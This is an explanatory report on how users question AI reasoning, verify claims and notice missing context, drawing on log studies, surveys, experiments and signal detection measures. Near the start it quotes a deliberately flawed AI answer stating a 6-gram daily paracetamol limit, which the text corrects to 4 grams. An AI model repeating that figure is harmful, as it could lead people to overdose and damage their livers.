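# How people check AI answers: questioning reasoning, verifying claims and noticing missing context

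## What are the three checks, and how is success measured?

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in fluent, confident prose, but some of what they write is wrong. Users can question an answer's reasoning, check its facts against an outside source, or notice that something necessary is missing. These three checks are forms of discernment, which here means judging the quality of what an AI produces. Researchers study them through conversation logs, surveys and controlled experiments. Psychologists studied the underlying abilities (spotting a bad argument, noticing an omission) well before chatbots existed.

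Suppose a person in bed with flu asks a model how much paracetamol to take (Americans know the drug as acetaminophen), and gets this reply:

This example of a flawed AI answer gives unsafe dosing advice: "You can buy paracetamol without a prescription, so an extra dose is safe whenever the fever comes back. The maximum for a healthy adult is 6 grams in 24 hours. You can take it with or without food." The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours, including any paracetamol in other medicines, and extra doses can cause serious liver damage even though the drug is sold without a prescription.

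The last sentence of the reply is true, but the rest has three faults, and each needs a different check. First, the opening sentence draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its correct premise, since shops sell plenty of things without a prescription that are harmful in large amounts. A reader can notice this without knowing any pharmacology by asking why the premise would imply the conclusion. Second, the figure of 6 grams is false, because the usual adult limit is 4 grams. Examining the logic wouldn't reveal this error, but checking the leaflet in the packet would. Third, the reply omits that many cold and flu remedies already contain paracetamol, so a person who takes the tablets along with a hot lemon sachet can exceed the limit without knowing it. To catch this, the reader has to think of something the reply doesn't mention.

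In practice, the checks can overlap. Someone who opens the leaflet to look up the limit will probably also see the warning about other products that contain the drug, and so notice the omission by accident. The division is still useful because a person can be good at following an argument but not know what a complete answer on medication would contain.

### The AI Fluency Framework

Dakan and Feller (2025), in *The AI Fluency Framework*, set out the scheme to which the three checks belong. Rick Dakan is a professor of creative technologies at Ringling College of Art and Design in Florida, and Joseph Feller is a professor of information systems at University College Cork. They wrote mainly for universities, and they define AI fluency as the ability to work with AI effectively, efficiently, ethically and safely. It has four competencies:

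- Delegation is deciding when and how to use AI, and which parts of a task to give it.
- Description is telling the AI what one wants well enough to get a useful result.
- Discernment is "accurately assessing the usefulness of AI outputs".
- Diligence is taking responsibility for what one makes with AI, and being open about having used it.

These categories overlap a little. Dakan and Feller place "thorough fact-checking" under diligence, as something a person does before releasing work, but fact-checking also counts as discernment when a user does it during a conversation. Their definition of "process discernment" has also changed. In the framework document, it means judging whether the collaboration between person and AI is going well. In the glossary to the course they produced with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, it covers how the AI reached its output. Anthropic's *AI Fluency* tells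 learners to look for "logical errors, lapses in attention, or inappropriate reasoning steps", which is much closer to questioning the reasoning.

A list of competencies describes what people should be able to do and does not measure whether they can do it, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out. Measurement needs something to count. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses the framework to define 24 specific behaviours, of which 11 are visible when a person chats with Claude. The other 13 happen elsewhere, for example being honest with colleagues about the part that AI played in some work. Three of the 11 visible behaviours belong to discernment, and their exact wording is:

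- "questions when AI reasoning doesn't hold up"
- "checks facts and claims that matter"
- "identifies when AI might be missing context"

Context can be missing from the user's question or from the model's answer. The person with flu may not have told the model about the lemon sachets or a liver condition. The model, in turn, might not have mentioned that cold remedies often contain paracetamol, which is true whoever is asking. Renee Hobbs, who teaches media literacy, had Claude score how she used it, and in *Getting Feedback from Claude* she describes the behaviour as "I share context that the AI could not know". This refers to context missing from the question, which the user can fix by supplying the detail.

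Users probably find it harder to notice context the model left out than context they left out themselves. They know their own circumstances and only have to see that these are relevant, but they may never have heard of a caveat the model omitted. People also tend to judge from the information in front of them without allowing for what is absent, which psychologists call omission neglect. A single count of "missing context" combines a task that is often easy with one that is often difficult, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that users are good at spotting gaps in a model's answers.

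### Making a check and getting it right

Two of the three wordings imply some success. A user can only question reasoning that "doesn't hold up" if the reasoning is bad, and checking claims "that matter" requires some judgement about which ones do. The index uses a cruder method, in which an AI classifier marks each behaviour as present or absent in a conversation. Anthropic explains questioning the model's reasoning as "asking it to explain its rationale", so a user who asks for the rationale behind a sound answer would presumably count as well. Anthropic reports that each of these three behaviours appeared in about a fifth of conversations or fewer, but gives no figure for how often the challenged answers were wrong.

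Chat logs also don't show checks that users make without typing anything, such as comparing a claim with what they already know. Anthropic's *Getting good at Claude*, a later guide based on more than 50,000 conversations, counts looking over an edited file or running a test as real verification, but says it only catches errors one can see. Wrong assumptions, missing context and plausible false claims go undetected.

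Whether a check succeeds is a separate matter from whether it happens. A user can ask for a source and accept an invented one. A user can dispute the correct limit of 4 grams and go away believing something else. To score success, a researcher has to know whether the answer was right in the first place, and then see what the person did with it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The person rejects the answer | The person accepts the answer |
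|---|---|---|
| **The answer is wrong** | Detected error | Overreliance |
| **The answer is right** | Underreliance (a false alarm) | Correct acceptance |

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the pair to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling. Trust influences it, but so does the wish to save time or effort, so a user who distrusts a model may still accept its answer when in a hurry. Some researchers also use the word for giving an AI a task it should not have. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense, which is easier to count.

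*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. In the flu case, for example, a patient who dismisses a correct warning about lemon sachets is in as much danger as one who believes a false limit.

Two rates summarise the table. The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that a person rejects. Both are needed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give a good reason not to count how often people agree with the AI instead: when a system is usually right, people who accept everything score well, although they are merely complying. Their review therefore included only experiments that looked directly at over- or underreliance, and just 22 papers from 729 search results met all their conditions. Under the definition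 they adopt, such experiments should measure whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference.

Dividing answers into right and wrong is a simplification. The reply about paracetamol is wrong in three ways and right about food, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models' output is often partly correct, or a matter of opinion. One way around this is to score separate statements instead of whole answers, as Peh and colleagues do. Each of the three checks then has its own kind of false alarm: disputing a sound step, rejecting a true figure, or demanding a caveat that would make no difference. Neither rate means much for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a job.

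### Telling good judgement from suspicion

A person who rejects every answer has an error detection rate of 100% but shows no ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Signal detection theory can separate this ability from a general tendency to be suspicious. Engineers and psychologists developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI systems and have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skill, use it to score how well candidates check an AI's work.

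The idea is that every answer seems wrong to the reader to some degree. Wrong answers seem more wrong on average, but some false claims look fine and some true ones look odd. The reader sets a cut-off and rejects any answer that seems more wrong than that. Two numbers describe the result.

Sensitivity: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

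The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, about 84% gives 1, and about 16% gives −1. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and right answers make. At d′ = 0, the person cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. When c is above zero, the person needs a good deal of evidence before rejecting an answer, and so accepts leniently; when it is below zero, the person rejects readily.

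Take two people, Ana and Ben, who each read the same 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected (of 80) | 8 | 40 |
| Error detection rate | 70% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.8 | about 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.4 | about −0.6 |

For Ana, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. For Ben, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(50%) is 0, so d′ is about 1.3. Ben catches more errors than Ana but is worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. He catches more because he rejects answers more readily, including half of the correct ones.

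Comparing them at the same level of suspicion shows this. If Ben became more careful and rejected only 10% of right answers, as Ana does, then with his sensitivity he would catch about 10 of the 20 errors, compared with her 14. If Ana became as suspicious as Ben, she would catch about 19, compared with his 18. These figures rest on the standard assumption that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not hold exactly for real people.

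Plain accuracy gives a similar result. Ana makes the right call on 86 answers and Ben on 58. Ben does worse by this measure than someone who accepts all 100 answers without reading them, who would be right 80 times. His caution can still be justified, because he misses only 2 errors where Ana misses 6. If a missed error does more than eight times as much harm as a needless rejection, as may well be the case with a drug dose, Ben's record is the better one. Even then, Ana would do better than Ben if she became as cautious as he is and kept her own ability to tell errors from correct answers.

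Who looks skilled depends on how success is measured. If a test counted only the errors people catch, Ben would rank first, and a course that made students more suspicious of everything would appear to work. Peh and colleagues guard against this by placing surprising but true statements alongside the false ones, and candidates lose credit for changing the true ones.

A person who catches all 20 errors has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the total, giving 20.5 out of 21. This correction is rough when the numbers of correct and incorrect answers differ. For example, someone who accepts all 100 answers gets a d′ of about 0.5 despite showing no discernment. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks. Labels also vary between studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is accepting correct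 advice and a "false alarm" is accepting incorrect advice, the reverse of the usage here. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c. The rates in that work also cover only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's, so they are not directly comparable with Ana's and Ben's.

All of these measures require knowing which answers are wrong, and ordinary conversation logs seldom include that information. Experimenters usually solve this by choosing or planting the errors themselves, which can be difficult with current models. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. Researchers can calculate d′ from planted errors, but they still don't learn how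 people behave when nobody has asked them to check. People who know there is something to find will probably reject answers more readily than they would in their ordinary work.

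## How often do people make these checks?

Chat logs and surveys produce very different figures. Users visibly checked a fact in about 9% of a sample of conversations with Claude. In a survey of Americans, 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least sometimes. Both figures can be accurate because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people.

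### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index uses 9,830 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the company's chat website, between 20 and 26 January 2026. In each conversation, the user and Claude went back and forth several times. A filter removed greetings, one-word exchanges, test messages and small talk before the AI classifier looked for the 11 visible behaviours.

The table gives the rates for the three checks, overall and by whether Claude made an artifact (a finished product such as a document, a program or an interactive tool).

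| | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioning reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Fact-checking | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Fact-checking was the rarest of the 11 behaviours. For comparison, users refined Claude's work over several messages in 85.7% of conversations and explained their goal before asking for help in 51.1%. The rates changed little from day to day or between the six languages Anthropic compared.

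Between 20.3% and 44.8% of conversations contained at least one of the three checks. The lower figure is the highest of the three rates, and the upper figure is their sum, which would be the true share only if no conversation contained more than one kind of check. The classifier therefore found none of the three checks in more than half of the conversations. The share with a check is probably lower across all use of Claude, because the sample leaves out people who read one answer and left.

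Conversations with artifacts made up 12.3% of the sample. Users in these conversations were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the reasoning (3.1 points). The largest relative difference was in fact-checking, which was about 40% less common. Yet these users put more effort into directing Claude, as they were more likely to explain their goal (64% against 49.3%) and to give examples of what they wanted (52.9% against 39.5%).

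Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat artifacts as finished because they look finished. Artifacts may also come from tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing the look of an app. Or users may evaluate them outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The data can't show which of these apply. The last explanation seems strongest for programs, because users can test a program by running it, without writing anything in the conversation. It seems weaker for documents, which can't be run.

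The largest differences in the index are between conversations with and without "iteration and refinement", which means building on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with iteration and 3.2% of those without, a 5.6-fold difference. They noticed missing context in 22.8% and 5.7%, a 4-fold difference. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and push back, but acknowledges that iteration and these checks are only correlated.

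A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that longer conversations offer more chances to question something. If every user had a 3% chance of questioning the reasoning in any given message, about 6% would do so at least once over two messages, and about 26% over ten. Users in the longer conversations would appear more than four times as discerning, even though everyone was equally likely to question any given message. The categories also overlap. A user who writes "you left out the shipping costs, please add them" is both identifying missing context and refining the work.

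Users iterated more when Claude made an artifact (94.1% of conversations against 84.5%), so iteration doesn't explain the lower rates of checking in those conversations. If only iteration mattered, the share of conversations in which users questioned Claude's reasoning would have been about 1.4 percentage points higher with artifacts, but it was 3.1 points lower.

### Replies in public chat logs

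A present-or-absent mark for a whole conversation treats one doubt the same as ten. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a smaller unit, an AI answer paired with the user's next message. They collected 489,283 such pairs in English from two sources. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them for research, and Biswas and Lin used those from the United States up to July 2025. An AI model sorted the users' messages into four groups:

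- Accepting means carrying on with the answer. The user doesn't have to say that they agree.
- Checking means asking for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, without offering a different answer.
- Challenging means saying that the answer is wrong, or proposing a correction or an alternative.
- Not qualifying covers the rest, for instance where the answer made no checkable claim or the reply ignored it.

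If the person with flu asks "Where does the 6 grams come from?", that counts as checking, while "The leaflet says 4 grams" counts as challenging, though it also shows that they checked the answer outside the chat. A message that does both counts as challenging. There is no separate group for messages about omissions. "You forgot that cold remedies contain it too" would presumably count as challenging, but "What if I'm also taking a cold remedy?" might well count as accepting, even though the same thought could lie behind both.

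Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying pairs. Biswas and Lin call both behaviors scrutiny. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The pairs with scrutiny make up about 22% of all pairs, qualifying or not. That figure leaves out the last answer in a conversation, which has no reply. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one such answer, about 18% of answers would have drawn visible scrutiny.

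Scrutiny was very unevenly spread. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny in more than 70% of those exchanges. One possible reason is that a first doubt leads to further doubts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to check or challenge an answer if they had done so with the previous one. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges only with others in the same conversation, the difference was close to zero in conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges and 3.9 points in those with at least ten. A correction for short conversations raised the 3.9 to 7.6.

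Users were 24.6 points more likely to challenge an answer after challenging the previous one than after accepting it. When the replies within each conversation were shuffled, the gap was still 18.3 points. So most of the clustering comes from differences between conversations, and only a small part comes from one doubt prompting the next.

Scrutiny-heavy conversations, meaning those in the top tenth, made up 14.0% of the longer conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. The reasons for heavy scrutiny are less clear. Some users may be more suspicious than others, and some may have had worse answers, for example when a model repeatedly failed to fix the same bug. Biswas and Lin can't separate these explanations because they did not assess whether the answers were right.

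For the same reason, the 28.7% figure alone doesn't show whether people check enough. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. A user who questions 29 answers at random will question about 3 of the wrong ones, while a user who chooses 29 with good judgement might question all 10. Differences between models are also hard to interpret. Within WildChat, users scrutinised 20.1% of qualifying answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.8% from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, a more capable model. People may have brought harder questions to the newer model, or expected more of it.

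The wording of an answer had little to do with what users did next. When an answer contained hedging words such as "may be", the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Of the nine answer features for which Biswas and Lin could make a stable comparison, only hedging was reliably linked to more checking relative to challenging, and the difference was small. It was clearer in technical help, where hedging went with slightly more checking and less challenging. These findings are observational, so the hedging may simply be a sign of harder questions.

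Biswas and Lin also tried to predict users' replies, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on features of the answer scored 0.55. Those based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59, and those based on everything together scored 0.62. Whether someone questions an answer therefore depends mostly on things the researchers didn't measure.

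The answers gave users little to check against. In 31.9% of qualifying pairs, the answer invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. Appeals to authority were detected by word patterns, and in a small audit about two-thirds of the matches were correct, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The gap was probably narrower on users' screens than in the data, because the transcripts don't preserve everything users saw. For example, Perplexity is a search tool that displays its sources, but only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address.

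The labels for users' replies have limits too. One person reviewed 650 of them without seeing the model's choice, and agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. Nobody has measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first. The 19% of "accepting" labels that the reviewer rejected matter most, because that group is so large. The scrutiny rate would stay at around 30% if these replies belonged under "not qualifying", but would be above 40% if they were checks and challenges.

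### What people say about themselves

Researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, part of an American non-profit that runs public-information campaigns, asked people directly. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025, in a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. One question asked respondents to say in their own words whether they check AI results and, if so, why and how. It drew 890 usable answers:

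| Answer | Share of the 890 |
|---|---|
| Check at least sometimes | 75% |
| – of which a general "yes" | 28% |
| – of which "always" | 13% |
| Check rarely or never | 24% |
| – of which a general "no" | 18% |

A quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with another source, usually a search engine or a website, and a few of them opened links the AI had provided. This is the survey's closest match to fact-checking in the sense used here. The true share may be higher, since people could say that they check without explaining how. But people also counted looser things as checking, such as reading a text for tone and grammar or seeing whether it answered the question, so the 75% should not be taken as the share who verify facts.

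Many respondents said they check because they know AI makes mistakes or have seen it make them. Others check when the topic is important or when an error would embarrass them at work. People who don't check said that they use AI only for trivial things, that they trust it, or that checking would cancel out the time saved. One wrote that AI can be trusted "because it has access to the entire internet". About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, and Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when errors are hard to spot.

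A smaller survey produced even higher figures. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify what they receive, 51% selectively and 11% never. The researchers recruited participants through university channels, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter were students. People recruited this way are probably more used to checking sources than the general public. The questionnaire also included an example of a hallucination (a plausible but false statement by a model), which visibly alarmed some participants and may have affected their answers to later questions.

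In the American survey, 13% of people said they "always" check, compared with 38% in the German-speaking sample. Part of the gap probably comes from how the answers were collected and grouped. In the American survey, someone who wrote only "yes, I check" was not counted as always checking, even if that was what they meant. In a separate survey of American workers by Resume Now, a company that sells tools for writing CVs, 40% said they review AI output every time and 18% said they usually trust it as it is. A company's marketing survey is weak evidence, but the 40% is close to the German-speaking figure.

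In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, 66% of employees said they rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Someone who checks only some answers could truthfully agree with both this statement and the one in the American survey, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Surveys will get high numbers whether they ask if people ever check or if they ever fail to.

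The rate is much lower in a survey that asked what people had done with health information. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people through a website that pays research participants. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information, 12 (about 19%) said they had cross-checked it and 30 said they had followed the advice. With so few people, the true rate of cross-checking could easily be 10% or 30%. Still, respondents cross-checked chatbots less often than search engines, health websites, forums or social media. They also followed chatbots' advice less often, so some may have seen no need to check advice they didn't intend to use.

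### Why the figures differ

The main rates look less contradictory once each one stands next to what it is a share of.

| Source | Rate | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8.7% check facts | Conversations with several exchanges |
| Biswas and Lin | 28.7% check or challenge | Replies to answers with a checkable claim |
| Yun and Bickmore | 19% cross-checked | People who got health information from a chatbot |
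| Kelley and colleagues | 75% check at least sometimes | People who answered an open question |
| Ryser and colleagues | 89% check always or selectively | Users in a mainly German and Swiss sample |

If 100 people each have ten conversations with an AI model and check a fact in exactly one of them, all 100 can truthfully say that they sometimes check. But a complete log would show fact-checking in only 10% of their conversations. So a gap between 75% and 8.7% is not, by itself, evidence that people overstate how much they check.

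Survey estimates of how often people check can depend heavily on who is counted. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, finds that 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to a passage of the report quoted by GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* discusses the 4% under a heading that says almost nobody clicks through, which is true only when people who don't use chatbots for news are included.

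People don't always click on a source to check the answer. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% say they want more detail, 44% want to verify the facts and 43% want to look at the source (they could give more than one reason). An earlier survey in six countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), asked about AI answers in search engines. A third of the people who saw these answers said they consistently click on the source links, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

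The two log studies report different rates, and the difference in units makes the gap harder to explain. A conversation contains several replies, so one would expect a higher rate per conversation than per reply. Yet Anthropic's per-conversation rate for each check is lower than the 28.7% of replies in Biswas and Lin's study. Biswas and Lin count any complaint that the model got something wrong as challenging, so "it still gives the same error" counts as much as a dispute about evidence. They also removed replies to answers with nothing to check, which raises their rate. Their dataset, ShareChat, consists of conversations that people chose to make public, perhaps in some cases because they had caught the AI in a mistake.

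Both kinds of log also miss checks that users don't mention in the chat. If a user opens the leaflet or asks a pharmacist and then moves on to the next question, Biswas and Lin would label the reply as accepting. Recording the user's web browsing alongside the chat would capture checks made online, but not those made with the leaflet or the pharmacist. Logs can also overcount checks, because some people ask a model to explain itself out of curiosity rather than doubt.

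Surveys can pick up checks that chat logs don't record, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Most people know they are supposed to check, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents tend to give answers that reflect well on them. Several participants told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify AI output, then admitted to relying on AI summaries without question. They may not have meant to mislead anyone, since people can easily think of checking as something they do to facts and forget that summaries contain facts too. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. By doing this for the same users, researchers could measure how much of the gap between the two comes from flattering answers and how much from unrecorded checks.

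## What makes a person check an answer or let it pass?

Whether someone checks an answer could depend on the person, the answer or the task. Long before chatbots, psychologists and communication researchers studied the similar problem of how people decide whether to believe what someone tells them. Two of their theories differ on where doubt comes from.

### Vigilance and default belief

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. People judge a source by whether it knows the subject and means well, and the content by how well it fits what they already believe. A passer-by can dismiss a drunk's report of a white elephant around the corner. But if a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, most people would believe him and correct their guess. Judging the content takes little effort,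 because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still watch where others are going.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, sets out a different view, truth-default theory. On this theory, people believe what they hear, and it doesn't occur to them that it might be false until something triggers the thought, such as a known motive to lie or a statement they already know to be false. Levine's favourite example comes from experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant, which real participants almost never suspect. He considers the default sensible because most people are honest most of the time.

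Sperber and colleagues object that people couldn't recognise a reason for doubt unless they were already watching for one. They also question experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose ideas Levine drew on. Gilbert's participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal showing whether each statement was true or false. When they were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them at first. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Later experiments used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic belief.

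Both theories are about people talking to people, and a chatbot's mistake isn't a lie. But if they also apply to a fluent chatbot, both imply that a user will probably accept a plausible error about something they don't know. Truth-default theory attributes this to the lack of anything to trigger doubt, and the vigilance account to the user's inability to judge either the source or the content well. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) argues that readers take fluent, confident prose as a sign of a trustworthy source whether or not it is accurate. A reader who knows nothing about the subject also has nothing to compare the content with.

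The theories differ more over errors the user could recognise. If vigilance always runs in the background, someone who knows the 4-gram limit for paracetamol should feel some doubt on reading "6 grams", even without looking for mistakes. Kubsch cites experiments in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted their knowledge, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. But a user who feels doubt may not act on it, and Kubsch suspects that a confident answer often prevents them from doing so. Kubsch's argument is theoretical and presents no new data. A contradiction with known facts is also a trigger in truth-default theory, so the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

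Levine's theory implies that participants in experiments probably doubt more than they would in ordinary life, because asking whether a message is true makes them consider that it might be false. Even so, Levine's *When to believe lies* puts average accuracy at telling truths from lies at 54%, where guessing would give 50%. In signal detection terms, making people suspicious changes their criterion but does little for their sensitivity. They catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

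### Who opens another page

*The Decision to Verify* recorded what people did when they could easily check a chatbot's answers. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, which got three right and three wrong. The researchers chose wrong answers that often turn up in searches. For example, one question was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, but some participants saw a reply naming Asian elephants, the subject of a later and more famous study.

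The chatbot's answers contained working links, and every question page had a button that opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's memories.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page on all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one on only some questions. On a typical question, about 55% of participants opened a non-AI page. If every participant had had that same chance on each question, only about six would have opened one on all six questions and about two would never have opened one.

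People often checked the chatbot's answers by opening a non-AI page, but they were about as likely to do so when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The data can't rule out a modest difference, though. People reached only 1% of these pages through the chatbot's own links.

Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. People with more trust were less likely to open a non-AI page or consult another AI tool, and more likely to ask the chatbot that gave the answer more questions. But trust left most of the variation unexplained. On the statistical model's scale, the tendency to open a non-AI page was 2.7 lower for people with one standard deviation more trust, while the remaining differences between people had a standard deviation of 5.3.

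Checking may also have lowered some people's trust in chatbots, rather than the reverse. The researchers measured trust after the task, when people who had checked would have seen the chatbot get several answers wrong.

Participants probably checked answers more often than people do in ordinary use. After each question, they rated how difficult it was for the chatbot, and under Levine's theory, giving that rating could itself trigger doubt. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

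At the end, participants described how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The researchers counted 115 of the 199 as describing checking only under certain conditions, but only 54 had browsing that varied between questions. Some people may overestimate how selective they are. Others may accurately say that they check only when a topic is unfamiliar, yet have checked all six questions because all six were obscure.

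### Trust, warmth and familiarity

In *The Decision to Verify*, two of the four factors below affected whether people accepted an answer but not whether they checked it.

| | Opening a non-AI page | Accepting a wrong answer | Accepting a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Less likely | More likely | More likely |
| Question seems hard for the chatbot | More likely | Less likely | Less likely |
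| More familiarity with the topic | No clear effect | More likely | More likely |
| Warm chatbot | No clear effect | More likely | No clear effect |

Trust led people to accept more of the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. Thinking that a question was too hard for the chatbot led them to reject more of both. Neither helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Like Ben in the earlier example, people who doubted the chatbot were quicker to reject its answers in general.

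The effect of familiarity is surprising, since one would expect knowledge of a topic to protect people. But average familiarity with the six topics was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the "more familiar" participants may have known just a little. A little knowledge could make these wrong answers more convincing. For example, someone who has heard about elephants and mirrors may find "Asian elephants" more believable than someone who hasn't. People who judge content by its fit with their existing beliefs, as the vigilance account describes, would then be more likely to accept the error. Real expertise might have the opposite effect, but the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

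To test warmth, the researchers gave half of the participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. Participants' odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high with this chatbot as with the neutral one. The researchers suggest that warmth sways people when sources conflict and they are unsure whom to believe. But the evidence that warmth matters mainly for wrong answers is weak, because its estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may simply make people more inclined to agree. It also had no clear effect on how often people chose the correct option. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner afterwards, and four of them said it put them off.

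The format of an answer can matter as well as its tone. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) asked 405 people in Poland to rate the credibility of two true and two false health texts from 1 to 5. One false text promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication. Each participant saw all four texts as online articles, as ChatGPT conversations or as forum posts.

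| | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chat format made false claims more believable but didn't do the same for true ones, so people were worse at telling them apart. Warmth and trust, by contrast, seem mostly to change how readily people agree. Forum posts had an even larger effect than the chat format, so the cause can't be unique to AI. The forum's effect may have been larger because it showed a username suggesting medical expertise. Participants who often used AI models were no more or less misled by the ChatGPT version than those who rarely did. The study used only two false texts, so the result may not hold for other topics, and it measured whether people believed the claims, not whether they checked them.

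### What people say prompts them to check

For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research organisation that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who follow the news and use chatbots at least weekly. It asked them to share their screens and think aloud while using a chatbot, and to go through some of their past conversations. The interviews can't show how common any habit is, but they show people's reasons in more detail than a survey does.

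People tended to check an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when the stakes were high. For example, an Indian interviewee checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own view. People looking up legal rights or procedures compared the answer with a government or law firm's website, and one American fully relied on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about.

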